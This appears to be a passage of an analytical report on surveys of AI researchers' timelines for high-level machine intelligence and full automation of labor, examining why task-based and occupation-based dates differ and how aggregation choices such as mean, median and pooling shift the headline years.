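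Her other replies address that problem more directly. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so sceptics of human-level AI would have had little reason to refuse. AI Impacts paid respondents, usually 50 dollars, to attract people with no special interest in the subject. In 2022, Grace sent some invitations under the logos of organisations known for their concern about AI, some under other logos and some without a logo. The initial response rates were similar, at 8 to 9 percent, though she notes that this was not a careful experiment.

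In the 2023 survey, about 95 percent of the people who answered any question reached the end, and on average 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. People most often skipped the question about when the occupation of AI researcher would become automatable, which 10 percent left unanswered. In 2022 only 73 percent finished, so that year's forecasts deserve somewhat less confidence.

Much of the public criticism concerned respondents' estimates of human extinction risk rather than their dates, as the title of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests. Grace's strongest reply is that the median risk remained at 5 percent among respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The *FAQ* reports no similar check for the dates. One would be useful because the people with a special interest in general intelligence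 gave the earliest 50 percent year in Müller and Bostrom's survey. However, such people must have been a minority in 2023, when 7.6 percent of respondents had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI.

The one known bias that affects the aggregate dates makes them slightly later. In 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, but they were only 84 percent as likely to respond as the average invited researcher.

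The sample would not have represented everyone who builds AI even if everyone invited had responded. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 survey acknowledge that it probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the six venues. These researchers see new systems before anyone else. If they share the opinions of their employers' leaders, including more of them would make the forecast dates earlier. Portfolio cites a separate panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of those companies did. But company leaders have products to sell and investors to convince, so their forecasts are not obviously better than those of academics.

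Critics also wondered whether AI Impacts had an incentive to produce alarming results, because Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on AI risk, paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace answers that money for this kind of survey is easy to find, and that AI Impacts used much of it to pay respondents, which reduces bias. The journal that published the 2016 survey also accepted the paper on the next two rounds, so reviewers have examined the method twice.

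A representative sample would still consist of experts in AI rather than in forecasting, a limitation that Grace and colleagues accept. Their respondents disagree so widely that most must be far from the truth, and their answers change substantially with how a question is framed. The average of many poor guesses is sometimes accurate, but nobody can yet tell whether that is true here. Grace argues that the guesses are still worth collecting, because governments deciding whether to regulate AI already rely on some view of the future, and informed guesses are a better basis for that view than the unstated assumptions of whoever is in charge. She also advises treating the numbers as rough estimates, a caution that newspaper headlines about 2042 tend to omit.

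## Why tasks and occupations get such different dates

In all four AI Impacts surveys, researchers put full automation of labor (FAOL) more than fifty years later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. Portfolio reports that the organisers of the 2024 round still don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and question wording may contribute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the gap as a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently when it is worded differently. Grace and colleagues agree only to the extent that HLMI and FAOL are the same event. Even if they are, calling the gap a framing effect doesn't identify which part of the wording matters.

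### What consistent answers would look like

Suppose an occupation is nothing more than a bundle of tasks. A baker's job is then mixing, kneading, baking, decorating, serving customers and cleaning up. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers can do all six, so they can do the baker's job, and the same goes for every other occupation. HLMI therefore implies FAOL, and by the rule on stricter events:

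P(HLMI by year *t*) ≤ P(FAOL by year *t*), for every *t*.

The 50 percent year for HLMI should be the same as the one for FAOL, or later.

FAOL does not imply HLMI in the same way. A bakery machine might make better bread than human bakers at a tenth of the cost but be clumsy at piping names onto birthday cakes. If it still did the job better overall, the occupation could be automated before all of its tasks could be. "Every task" might also include things that nobody does for a living. For both reasons, HLMI is harder to reach than FAOL, so respondents have a reason to expect HLMI later.

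The 2023 forecasts put FAOL later than HLMI, even though FAOL is the easier milestone. If the chance of HLMI rises evenly from 10 percent by 2027 to 50 percent by 2047, it is about 30 percent by 2037. The forecast chance of FAOL by 2037 is only 10 percent.

The inequality holds only if both forecasts rest on the same assumptions and "task" covers everything a worker does. Respondents who made different assumptions for the two forecasts, or who understood "task" more narrowly, could have given these dates without contradicting themselves. They may also have been inconsistent, for example because earlier survey questions influenced their answers.

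### The dates for single occupations

The FAOL group also forecast dates for four individual occupations. Grace and colleagues plot the dates from the 2023 survey on a chart without printing the years. However, the chart lists milestones in order of date and includes tasks whose years they do print, so readers can estimate the dates for the occupations.

The last column of the table shows how much the expected wait shortened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It covers only people who received the fixed-probabilities format, and compares their average expected wait for a 50 percent chance after removing the most extreme answers.

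| Milestone | Type | 50 percent year (2023 survey) | Fall in expected wait since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salesperson | Occupation | 2035 or slightly earlier | 3 years |
| Truck driver | Occupation | About 2035 | None |
| Wiring a new house | Task | 2040 | New in 2023 |
| Writing a high-quality machine learning paper | Task | 2042 | New in 2023 |
| HLMI | Every task | 2047 | 12 years |
| Solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics | Task | 2050 | New in 2023 |
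| Surgeon | Occupation | 2050 or later | 6 years |
| AI researcher | Occupation | After surgeon, before 2116 | 22 years |
| Occupation that the respondent named as among the last | Occupation | – | 32 years |
| FAOL | Every occupation | 2116 | 38 years |

The dates for truck drivers and retail salespeople are consistent with the HLMI date, because machines could do those jobs before they can do every task, but the date for AI researchers is not. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than human workers by 2047, which should include every task in AI research. Yet their 50 percent year for the occupation of AI researcher was after 2050. The conflict between tasks and occupations therefore appears even for a single job that the respondents know very well.

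Respondents named occupations they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and Grace and colleagues sorted these into O\*NET's categories. In 2023, 91 respondents named a job in computing or mathematics, 77 in the life, physical or social sciences, 56 in healthcare practice or technical healthcare work, 49 in management, and 39 in arts, design, entertainment, sports or media.

Computing may have come first because the survey had just mentioned AI researchers. Respondents also know the difficulties of their own work better than those of a social worker or a roofer. Whatever the reason, many of them had a job like their own in mind when they reached the FAOL question.

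### Could a disruption to science explain the gap?

Only respondents forecasting HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those forecasting FAOL could allow for a war or a pandemic that stopped AI research, and so give a later date.

The 2023 forecasts make it possible to estimate how likely such a disruption would have to be. Suppose respondents considered HLMI and FAOL equally difficult, and believed that a disruption would prevent both. Their probability for FAOL by 2037 would then be their probability for HLMI, about 30 percent, multiplied by the chance that no disruption occurs. If *d* is the chance of a disruption:

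(1 − *d*) × 30 percent = 10 percent.

This gives *d* = 67 percent, so researchers would have to see a two-in-three chance of science breaking down within 14 years of the survey. A more ordinary fear of disruption, such as a 10 percent chance, would only lower the FAOL figure from 30 percent to 27 percent.

The FAOL group's other answers don't suggest that they were so pessimistic. They gave machines an even chance of being able to replace truck drivers by about 2035, which would be odd if they expected research to collapse around then. Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so people in the FAOL group couldn't have noticed that theirs lacked a condition, and some probably assumed normal scientific progress anyway. The missing condition may account for a few years of the gap, but hardly for 69 years.

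The two questions also differ because of a mistake in the fixed-years format, where the last date in the HLMI question is 40 years ahead instead of the usual 50. Grace and colleagues explain that the error was made in an earlier survey and that they kept it for consistency. Some people may spread their answers over whatever range they see, so the shorter range could have led to earlier dates for HLMI. Respondents to this format put the 50 percent chance of HLMI 34 years away. Scaling that from a 40-year range to a 50-year range would give about 43 years. The mistake could explain up to nine years of the gap, but only among the half of respondents who received this format.

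### Physical work

The word "occupation" may make people think of plumbers, nurses and farm workers, while "task" may suggest computer work, especially to people who work at a computer themselves. If so, the HLMI date would be a forecast for cognitive work, and the FAOL date would also include the time needed to build capable robots. Grace and colleagues raised this possibility in the January 2024 preprint of their paper, based on their experience testing the questions, but left it out of the journal version.

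Respondents' forecasts for individual physical tasks suggest that slow progress in robotics does not explain the 69-year gap. For it to do so, they would have to expect most of those years to pass before machines could do physical work. In 2023, they gave machines at least an even chance of being able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee within ten years. They also expected machines to be able to wire a new house seven years before HLMI.

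The order of the four occupations is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. Truck drivers and shop assistants spend much of their day driving, lifting and carrying, but their jobs have the earliest dates. AI researchers work mainly at a desk, and their job has the latest. Construction, farming and repair work are not among the five categories that respondents most often named as last to become automatable. Healthcare and some of the laboratory sciences include a lot of physical work, so views about robots may have influenced some answers. But most jobs in the other categories require little manual skill.

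### Adoption despite the instruction

"Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works, rather than a set of machines that engineers could build. Some respondents may have overlooked the instruction to think about feasibility, or remembered the name better than the instruction. Grace and colleagues mention this possibility in the preprint but not in the journal version.

People who study AI often expect a long delay between when machines can do a task and when employers use them for it. *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a keynote at one of the conferences whose authors AI Impacts surveys, argues that no milestone companies might reach in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Economists seem to agree. According to NDTV, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to imagine that AI surpasses people at many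 cognitive and physical tasks, they projected that 55 percent of American adults would still be in the labour force in 2050, down from about 62 percent. A researcher with similar views who mistook FAOL for a question about employment would give a very late date.

The word "all" would make that date later still. A country might let machines do almost every job but legally require human judges for another century. A respondent thinking about adoption would then have to put full automation at least a century away.

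However, adoption does not explain the dates for individual occupations well. Respondents gave truck driving an earlier date than AI research. If they had been thinking about adoption, AI research should have had one of the earliest dates and truck driving a later one. AI companies have the skills and a strong commercial reason to automate their own research, and they don't need to replace a fleet of vehicles or convince nervous patients. The AI as Normal Technology keynote observes that software engineers and AI researchers have had to adapt to AI before lawyers and journalists. Self-driving trucks need permission to use public roads, and a haulage company may keep its vehicles for many years.

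Respondents who were thinking about legal or social resistance would also have had reason to name judges or priests as the last to be replaced. But the five categories that respondents named most often include neither legal occupations nor community and social service, the O\*NET category that includes the clergy. Some respondents probably answered about adoption, but it is unlikely that most did.

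### An occupation may be more than its listed tasks

The claim that FAOL should come no later than HLMI assumes that an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Many workers would say that their job also involves deciding what needs doing, coordinating with other people and taking responsibility when something goes wrong. AI Impacts could count these as tasks too, but a respondent may think of a task as something with clear instructions and a recognisable end, such as translating a contract. Machines that could do every task of that kind might still be unable to run a translation agency.

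AI research offers the best evidence that respondents drew this distinction. In the survey's task of producing a machine learning paper, the machine is given a one-sentence description of a research question. It has to conduct a study to help answer the question and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, without further human input. Respondents gave this an even chance by 2042, but put full automation of the AI researcher occupation after 2050. The task leaves out other parts of a researcher's job, such as choosing the question, noticing when it was the wrong one to ask, persuading colleagues to share their data, and deciding which unfinished projects to abandon.

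Computing follows the same pattern. In 2023, respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a website that handles payments from scratch by 2028. Yet when asked which occupations would be the last to become automatable, they named the computing and mathematics category most often. They evidently did not think that being able to write a business's software would be enough for AI to replace the people who work on it.

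In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson model each occupation as a bundle of tasks and argue that automating some of them can leave work that requires either more or less expertise. They compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Automation took over many of the accounting clerks' simpler tasks, so the remaining work required more expertise. Wages rose, but fewer people held the job. For inventory clerks, automation removed more of the skilled work, so more people could do what was left, and employment grew while wages fell.

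Neither job disappeared when its old tasks did. A list of what accounting clerks did in 1980 would describe the job poorly today. Someone who reads "every task" as today's tasks and "accounting clerk" as whatever accounting clerks do in the future has good reason to expect machines to master the tasks first. But if "every task" includes each new task as it appears, HLMI still implies FAOL. Autor and Thompson studied wages and employment rather than forecasts, so their work shows why a respondent might separate tasks from occupations but doesn't show that any respondent did.

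Recent experience may also encourage people to separate tasks from occupations. NDTV reports that economists at Anthropic found programmers to be among the workers most exposed to AI, with 75 percent of their tasks covered, but found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in highly exposed occupations. These results concern actual use rather than feasibility, but they may influence how people picture the automation of a job.

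This explanation fits the date for AI researchers better than explanations based on disruption, robots or adoption do, but it does not easily explain the size of the gap. A respondent would have to believe that machines could do anything a person can specify by 2047, but would not learn the unspecified part of every job until 2116. Machines that were better than people at every well-defined task would presumably speed up the research needed for the rest, so a delay of 69 years is hard to defend.

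### Thinking about the hardest job

The FAOL group gave dates for the four example occupations and for the occupation they expected to be automated last before giving a date for all occupations. A respondent who had just given "mathematician" an even chance of being automated by 2100 could hardly choose 2080 for FAOL. HLMI respondents did not have to name the hardest task, so they could give a date for "every task" without considering any difficult examples.

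The changes between 2022 and 2023 suggest that people based their FAOL answers on the hardest jobs. Their expected wait for FAOL fell by 38 years, close to the fall of 32 years for the occupation they named as among the last to be automated. The wait fell by only three years for retail salespeople and not at all for truck drivers. These estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 13 to 62 years for FAOL and 5 to 59 for the last occupation. The pattern doesn't prove that the order of the questions mattered, because a careful respondent would have thought about the hardest jobs without a reminder.

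The earlier questions about truck driving and retail sales could have had the opposite effect, making full automation seem closer, because both had dates about 12 years away. HLMI respondents may have had easy examples in mind too. The aggregate forecast gave 33 of the survey's 39 narrower tasks at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years. If people answered questions about those tasks first, "every task" might have reminded them of folding laundry and writing pop songs.

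In "Support Theory" (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation for why examples change people's estimates. They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Listing the specific ways something could happen usually makes it seem more likely. For example, people gave a higher total probability to dying of heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause than other people gave to dying of "natural causes", although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

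FAOL happens by 2060 only if every occupation is automatable by then, so one exception is enough to prevent it. When respondents think about surgeons, AI researchers and their own choice of the last occupation to be automated, they are thinking of specific ways FAOL could fail to happen by 2060. Support theory predicts that failure will then seem more likely, so FAOL will seem less likely by any given year and its date will move later, which matches the direction of the gap. If AI Impacts had instead asked people to list ways engineers might automate surgery, the theory would predict an earlier date.

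A related mistake could have made the HLMI date too early. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman wrote in the 1970s that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. HLMI's requirement of "every task" is an extreme case, because machines must succeed at thousands of things. A respondent who thinks of it as a single achievement may overlook how many ways machines could fall short.

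A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a respondent gives each of ten occupations a 90 percent chance of being automatable by 2060. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them are automatable is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or 35 percent.

Suppose each of ten occupations has a 90 percent chance of being automatable by a certain year. If those chances are independent, the chance that all ten are automatable by then is about 35 percent. If one breakthrough would make all ten automatable together, the chance is 90 percent. With a hundred occupations, the chance falls to about 0.003 percent in the independent case and stays at 90 percent in the other. Someone who imagines separate projects to build a robot surgeon, a robot teacher and a robot chef will therefore forecast a much later date for full automation than someone who imagines one general system that can learn any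 job. The true figure for ten occupations is probably between 35 and 90 percent, because advances in AI help with many jobs at once but each job also has its own problems.

The calculation helps explain why people put FAOL later than HLMI only if they treated occupations as independent but did not treat tasks that way. There are many more tasks than occupations, so anyone who treated both as independent would give HLMI the later date. The order of the questions may have led people to treat the two differently, because only the FAOL group had just considered several occupations one by one.

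It is less clear that the way a question is asked could move a date by 69 years. In the 2023 survey, the dates for HLMI differed by 17 years between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats. But larger effects are possible. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people saw examples of the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers have more practice with numbers than most graduates, but no more experience than anyone else of predicting when human work will end. The FAOL answers are also polarised, so a change in the question that led a minority of respondents to give extremely distant dates could greatly change the aggregate forecast.

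### An experiment to separate the explanations

The evidence favours the explanation that people understand "task" and "occupation" differently, and being asked to think of the hardest job probably increased that difference. But AI Impacts varied the wording and the preceding questions together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. The anonymised answers published by Grace and colleagues allow a partial test, because AI Impacts chose each person's four narrow tasks at random. If people given difficult tasks, such as proving publishable theorems, also gave later dates for HLMI, that would be evidence that examples influence the answers.

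A new experiment could vary three features of the survey independently. AI Impacts could randomly ask half of its respondents about every task and the other half about every occupation. Within each half, it could ask a random half to estimate dates for several examples and name the hardest one before giving their main answer. It could then show the instruction about disruption to science to a random half of each of these four groups. The resulting eight groups would have about 310 people each if as many responded as in 2023.

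If the preceding questions cause the gap, removing them should bring FAOL dates much closer to HLMI dates, and asking them before the HLMI question should make HLMI dates later. If the words "task" and "occupation" cause it, the gap should remain whether or not people consider examples first. If people expect a disruption to science, both dates should be later when they aren't told to ignore it.

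AI Impacts could then check how people understood the question by asking them, after they gave a date, whether they had counted physical work, whether they had counted decisions about what work to do, and whether they were thinking of machines that could be built or machines already in use. If physical work explains the gap, for example, HLMI respondents who counted it should give dates much closer to those for FAOL.

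A ninth group could answer both questions side by side. Some would probably notice the conflict and give the same date for both. Those who still put FAOL decades later could name an occupation that machines couldn't do despite being able to do every task in it, and explain why.

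## Turning the AI Impacts answers into one date

AI Impacts combined many people's answers to calculate the 50 percent years that newspapers quote from the 2023 survey, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. No respondent gave these dates. Adamczewski repeated the calculation in 2024 with new code and found that some of its steps hardly affect the dates, while others move them by decades or even centuries.

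### Fitting a curve to three answers

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. These pairs fall at different points on the curve of probability over time, depending on the question format and the person, so an analyst needs a complete curve for each respondent before combining the answers.

Grace and colleagues used gamma curves. In a gamma distribution, the chance that the event happens around *t* years after the survey is proportional to

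*t*^(*k* − 1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*),

where *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it over a longer or shorter period. For each respondent, a computer looks for the *k* and *θ* that bring the curve closest to the three answers. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the respondent's probabilities and *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ are the curve's probabilities for the same years, it minimises

(*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)² + (*p*₃ − *q*₃)².

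A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two answers exactly but usually not all three. Adamczewski noticed that the worst fits matched two answers and missed the third badly. One respondent gave a milestone a 90 percent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98 percent. The squared error is only about 0.01, but the curve reduces the chance of not reaching the milestone by then from 10 percent to 0.02 percent. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15 percent of the fits were extremely poor.

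He tried a different measure of error, the log loss, which penalises such mistakes heavily. He also tried curves he designed to pass through all three answers. Neither changed the aggregate forecast much, probably because most of the gamma fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why.

### Mean and median

Once everyone has a curve, the analyst has to combine them. Grace and colleagues took the mean of the probabilities for each year. With *n* respondents, the aggregate probability by year *t* is

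*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*.

The alternative is the median, the middle value when the probabilities are sorted from lowest to highest. The table compares the two for three invented respondents whose 50 percent years are about 7, 50 and 80 years after the survey. All three have gamma curves with *k* = 2.

| Years after the survey | Optimist | Moderate | Sceptic | Mean | Median |
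|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 4% | 2% | 26% | 4% |
| 20 | 96% | 14% | 7% | 39% | 14% |
| 35 | 100% | 33% | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| 50 | 100% | 50% | 28% | 59% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 85% | 62% | 82% | 85% |

The mean probability reaches 50 percent after 35 years and the median after 50. At first the mean is higher, because the optimist alone contributes up to 33 percentage points. By year 100 the median is higher, because the sceptic's low probability pulls the mean down.

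If the sceptic's 50 percent year were 800 years away instead of 80, the median would stay the same, but the mean would reach 50 percent after 50 years instead of 35 years. It would take about 650 years to reach 80 percent, because the other two respondents alone can raise it no higher than 67 percent.

Averaging people's years instead of their probabilities would work far worse. Among respondents given the fixed-probabilities questions, the median wait for a 50 percent chance of FAOL was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years, because a few people gave enormous numbers.

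Averaging probabilities has the opposite weakness, since the mean barely changes when a low probability becomes an extremely low one. In an example from Adamczewski, one forecaster says 10 percent and another lowers their forecast from 1 to 0.1 percent, but the mean falls only from 5.5 to 5.05 percent. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which falls from 3.2 to 1.0 percent in the same example. He couldn't use it here because many respondents answered 0 or 100 percent, and a single answer of 0 can pull the result down to 0.

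In the real data, the mean and the median differ mostly at the two ends of the curve. Adamczewski found that the median starts below the mean and later rises above it for HLMI, FAOL and all four example occupations. The difference is greatest for FAOL. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents gave FAOL a very low probability, while a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers split into two large clusters, one near 0 percent and one near 100 percent, so an average of around 50 percent describes few respondents. Answers for HLMI also vary widely, but they never split into two clusters.

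### Seventeen years or thirty-four

In 2023, the combined forecast from people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format was a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 17 years, or by 2040. In the fixed-years format, it was a 50 percent chance within 34 years, or by 2057. Nobody knows which format produces better forecasts, so there is no obvious reason to prefer either date.

The difference is already there before anyone fits a curve. These are the median answers, as Adamczewski reports them:

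| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10 percent chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50 percent chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90 percent chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

The median respondent gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 20 years in one format and within 40 in the other. Answers about retail sales differed in a similar way. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do a retail salesperson's whole job by 2043. In the other format, about 85 percent of respondents named 2043 or an earlier year for the same probability.

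The raw answers also show the gap between HLMI and FAOL, so curve fitting is not its source. The median time to a 50 percent chance is 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL, a gap of 50 years.

But the FAOL date relies heavily on extrapolation. In the fixed-years format, at least half the respondents gave FAOL no more than a 10 percent chance within 50 years, the longest period in the question. Their 50 percent years therefore come entirely from the shape of the fitted curves. Adamczewski's finding that other types of curve give similar aggregates is somewhat reassuring, but those curves also extend three answers into a period the respondents said nothing about.

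### Adamczewski's single date

Grace and colleagues pooled the answers from the two formats but kept the HLMI and FAOL answers separate, whereas Adamczewski pooled them all. Because more than twice as many people had answered the HLMI question, he resampled the FAOL answers, drawing some of them more than once, to give both questions equal weight. He then took the median for each year.

| Answers | Method | 20 percent year | 50 percent year | 80 percent year |
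|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, with equal weight | Flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows are Adamczewski's figures for the earlier method. His 50 percent year for FAOL is 2110, but Grace and colleagues published 2116, which is the correct date to cite for their result. They give 2116 several times and also describe it as a 93-year forecast, which matches a survey held in 2023. Adamczewski quotes 2116 elsewhere in his reanalysis and doesn't explain the difference.

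Pooling accounts for most of the move from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski applied the median to each question separately, the 50 percent years were very similar to the published ones, so using the median instead of the mean matters little at that level. It matters much more at the 80 percent level, where his pooled date of 2103 is earlier than the published method's date for either question. That could not happen if he had pooled the answers and still taken the mean. The published year 2843 results from a minority who think FAOL is extremely remote or will never happen, just as a minority produced the 650 years in the invented example.

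Adamczewski has high confidence in his flexible curves, which barely affect the result, moderate confidence in pooling the two questions, and "very low" confidence that using the median is an improvement. He chose the median mainly for convenience, because taking the median of the probabilities gives the same curve as taking the median of the years. The 20 and 80 percent years in the last row depend on this choice.

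Adamczewski's remaining change, in which he has very high confidence, is to show how much respondents disagree. Grace and colleagues drew a 95 percent confidence interval around their aggregate curves. This narrow band indicates how precisely the survey measures the average opinion, but a casual reader could mistake it for the range of opinions. A band containing 95 percent of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart, so he shows the middle half, leaving out the lowest and highest quarters. The middle half runs from a 1 percent to a 60 percent chance of automation by 2048, and from 25 to 100 percent by 2103.

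### One date or two

Adamczewski's main argument for pooling is that most people will remember only one number from a survey, and if the organisers publish two, writers can pick the one that suits them. He also points out that Grace and colleagues already combine the two question formats, although one gives a date twice as far away as the other. If sensitivity to wording were a reason to keep answers separate, they would have to publish four dates instead of two.

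But the two formats describe the same event in the same words, whereas respondents may have pictured different things when they read about HLMI and FAOL. If a contractor expects a bridge to open in 2030 and the whole motorway in 2040, 2035 is not a better estimate of either. Similarly, 2073 may not be a forecast of anything a respondent had in mind.

The pooled date also depends on weighting the two questions equally. Equal weights are reasonable if HLMI and FAOL are two versions of one question, since there is then no reason to favor either version, but they are arbitrary if the questions differ. Someone interested in what AI will be able to do might give more weight to HLMI, particularly if respondents put FAOL later because of obstacles largely unrelated to AI's abilities. Someone planning for the end of paid work might give more weight to FAOL, though it also concerns feasibility rather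 than adoption.

Pooling also hides the 69-year gap between the answers to two very similar questions, which suggests that many researchers have no settled opinion about when machines will surpass people at work. Adamczewski acknowledges in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" for this reason, and he wants the separate results to remain available. The pooled curve gives a rough picture of how uncertain researchers are, but the separate dates are safer for anything that depends on the definition, including comparisons with other surveys.

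### Which date people quote

To find out which date other writers use, Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the January 2024 preprint. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

Seven articles are a very small sample, and Google Scholar's ranking doesn't produce a random one. But the same habit is easy to find elsewhere. When the journal version appeared in October 2025, a trade news site ran the story under the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also gives 2047 as the survey's result, and mentions the question about full automation only when discussing the weaknesses of surveys. Portfolio gives both dates for the 2024 round, though it puts 2042 first and presents 2098 as evidence that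 the answer depends on the question.

Writers may quote only the HLMI date without meaning to be selective. Grace and colleagues report it first, more than twice as many people answered that question, and "high-level machine intelligence" sounds closer to what most writers mean by human-level AI. However, three of the six articles that gave only this date mention catastrophic or existential risk in their titles, and an earlier date makes such risks seem more urgent. Grace and colleagues give both dates in their abstract, so anyone who read it had seen the later one.

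The omission matters because a government that hears only one date could be swayed by it in deciding whether human-level AI is a problem for people now at work or for their grandchildren. A 40-year-old in 2023 could expect to be alive in 2047 but not in 2116.

The pooled date can mislead in the other direction. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, a post that republished parts of the reanalysis, is right that 2073 is later than the usual 2047. But 2073 is also 43 years earlier than the FAOL date, so it would make experts' timelines look shorter to a reader who had heard only about FAOL.

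Adamczewski would quote two points in public statements, a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103, but these still leave out which question people answered. It would be more accurate to say that in the 2023 survey, AI researchers on average gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, while a separate group gave the same chance that machines could do so for every occupation by 2116.

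Before treating the move from 2047 to 2042 between survey rounds as a change of opinion, a reader should check that AI Impacts calculated both dates the same way. According to Adamczewski, AI Impacts planned to use his code for later surveys, and the code can produce either means or medians.

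## Ninety percent of tasks, or ninety-nine: definitions by share of work

AI Impacts' definition of HLMI covers every task. Other researchers have instead asked when machines will be able to do a given share of tasks, such as 90 or 99 percent. The dates forecast depend heavily on the share.

### Half, 90 percent or 99 percent of paid tasks

In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked randomly chosen attendees of three AI conferences about "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do". The word "currently" excludes kinds of work that appeared after the survey. Each task counts once, whether ten people do it or ten million. Machines had to do a task at least as well as a typical human, and respondents were forecasting feasibility rather than adoption.

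The 164 people who completed the questionnaire forecast when machines could collectively do 50, 90 and 99 percent of these tasks. They also forecast when a single, broadly capable system could do 90 and 99 percent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported the combined forecasts as numbers of years away. The table shows them as dates, counted from 2018.

| Threshold | 10 percent year | 50 percent year | 90 percent year |
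|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent of tasks, any number of systems | 2021 | 2030 | 2046 |
| 90 percent of tasks, any number of systems | 2028 | 2043 | 2067 |
| 90 percent of tasks, one system | 2034 | 2051 | 2078 |
| 99 percent of tasks, any number of systems | 2040 | 2068 | 2115 |
| 99 percent of tasks, one system | 2046 | 2074 | 2117 |

Raising the threshold from 90 to 99 percent of tasks moved the year by which respondents expected a 50 percent chance of reaching it from 2043 to 2068. The same people gave both dates, so a difference between samples cannot explain the gap. However, they saw the shares in rising order, which may have encouraged them to space their answers further apart.

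Fifteen respondents gave at least one wait of more than 5,000 years, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues took to mean "never". All 15 gave such an answer for 99 percent of tasks, but only six did for 90 percent when any number of systems could share the work. The combined forecasts leave these answers out, so their dates are somewhat too early, especially for 99 percent.

Requiring one system to do all the work added less time, eight years at the 90 percent threshold and six at 99 percent. Respondents evidently thought that once engineers could build machines for nearly every task, they would not need much longer to build one machine that could do all of those tasks.

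The respondents' answers were not entirely consistent. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked directly what share of tasks machines would be able to do in ten years, the median answer was 60 percent. Someone who expects 60 percent by 2028 should think it more likely than not that machines will be able to do half by then. But the combined forecast didn't reach a 50 percent chance of machines doing half of all tasks until 2030.

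### More than 90 percent, and better than the median paid worker

In late 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from two leading machine learning conferences for *Forecasting AI Progress*. They defined human-level machine intelligence as the point when machines can collectively perform "almost all tasks (>90% of all tasks)" that are economically relevant, and do so "better than the median human paid to do that task".

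This wording puts a number on "almost all" and makes clear that in surgery, for example, the machine has to outperform the median surgeon rather than the median member of the public. Like Müller and Bostrom's definition, it has no cost requirement.

The combined forecast of 289 researchers gave this event a 50 percent chance by 2060. Zhang and colleagues also asked the people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey the old question about every task again, and could match 49 people's answers from both years. As a group, these people moved the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance from 2062 to 2076.

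In 2019, one group gave 2060 for more than 90 percent of tasks, and another gave 2076 for every task. We would expect a later date for the stricter event, but the 16-year gap is not a good estimate of how long researchers expected the remaining tasks to take. Chance could explain the second group's move from 2062 to 2076, because 49 people are too few to measure a shift of that size. The "every task" wording also required machines to be cheaper than people.

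A year earlier, Gruetzemacher's respondents had given 2043 for 90 percent of tasks, 17 years sooner than the date in Zhang's survey. The question format probably explains much of this difference. Gruetzemacher's team used only fixed-probabilities questions. Zhang and colleagues used both formats, and found that the fixed-probabilities format produced waits 57 percent shorter than the fixed-years format. If the waits from the two formats averaged 41 years, the time from 2019 to 2060, they would be about 25 and 57 years. So the researchers in Zhang's survey who answered in Gruetzemacher's format may have put the event at around 2044. This calculation is rough, because a combined forecast is not an average of waits, but it suggests that the definitions explain little of the difference.

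### What the American public expected

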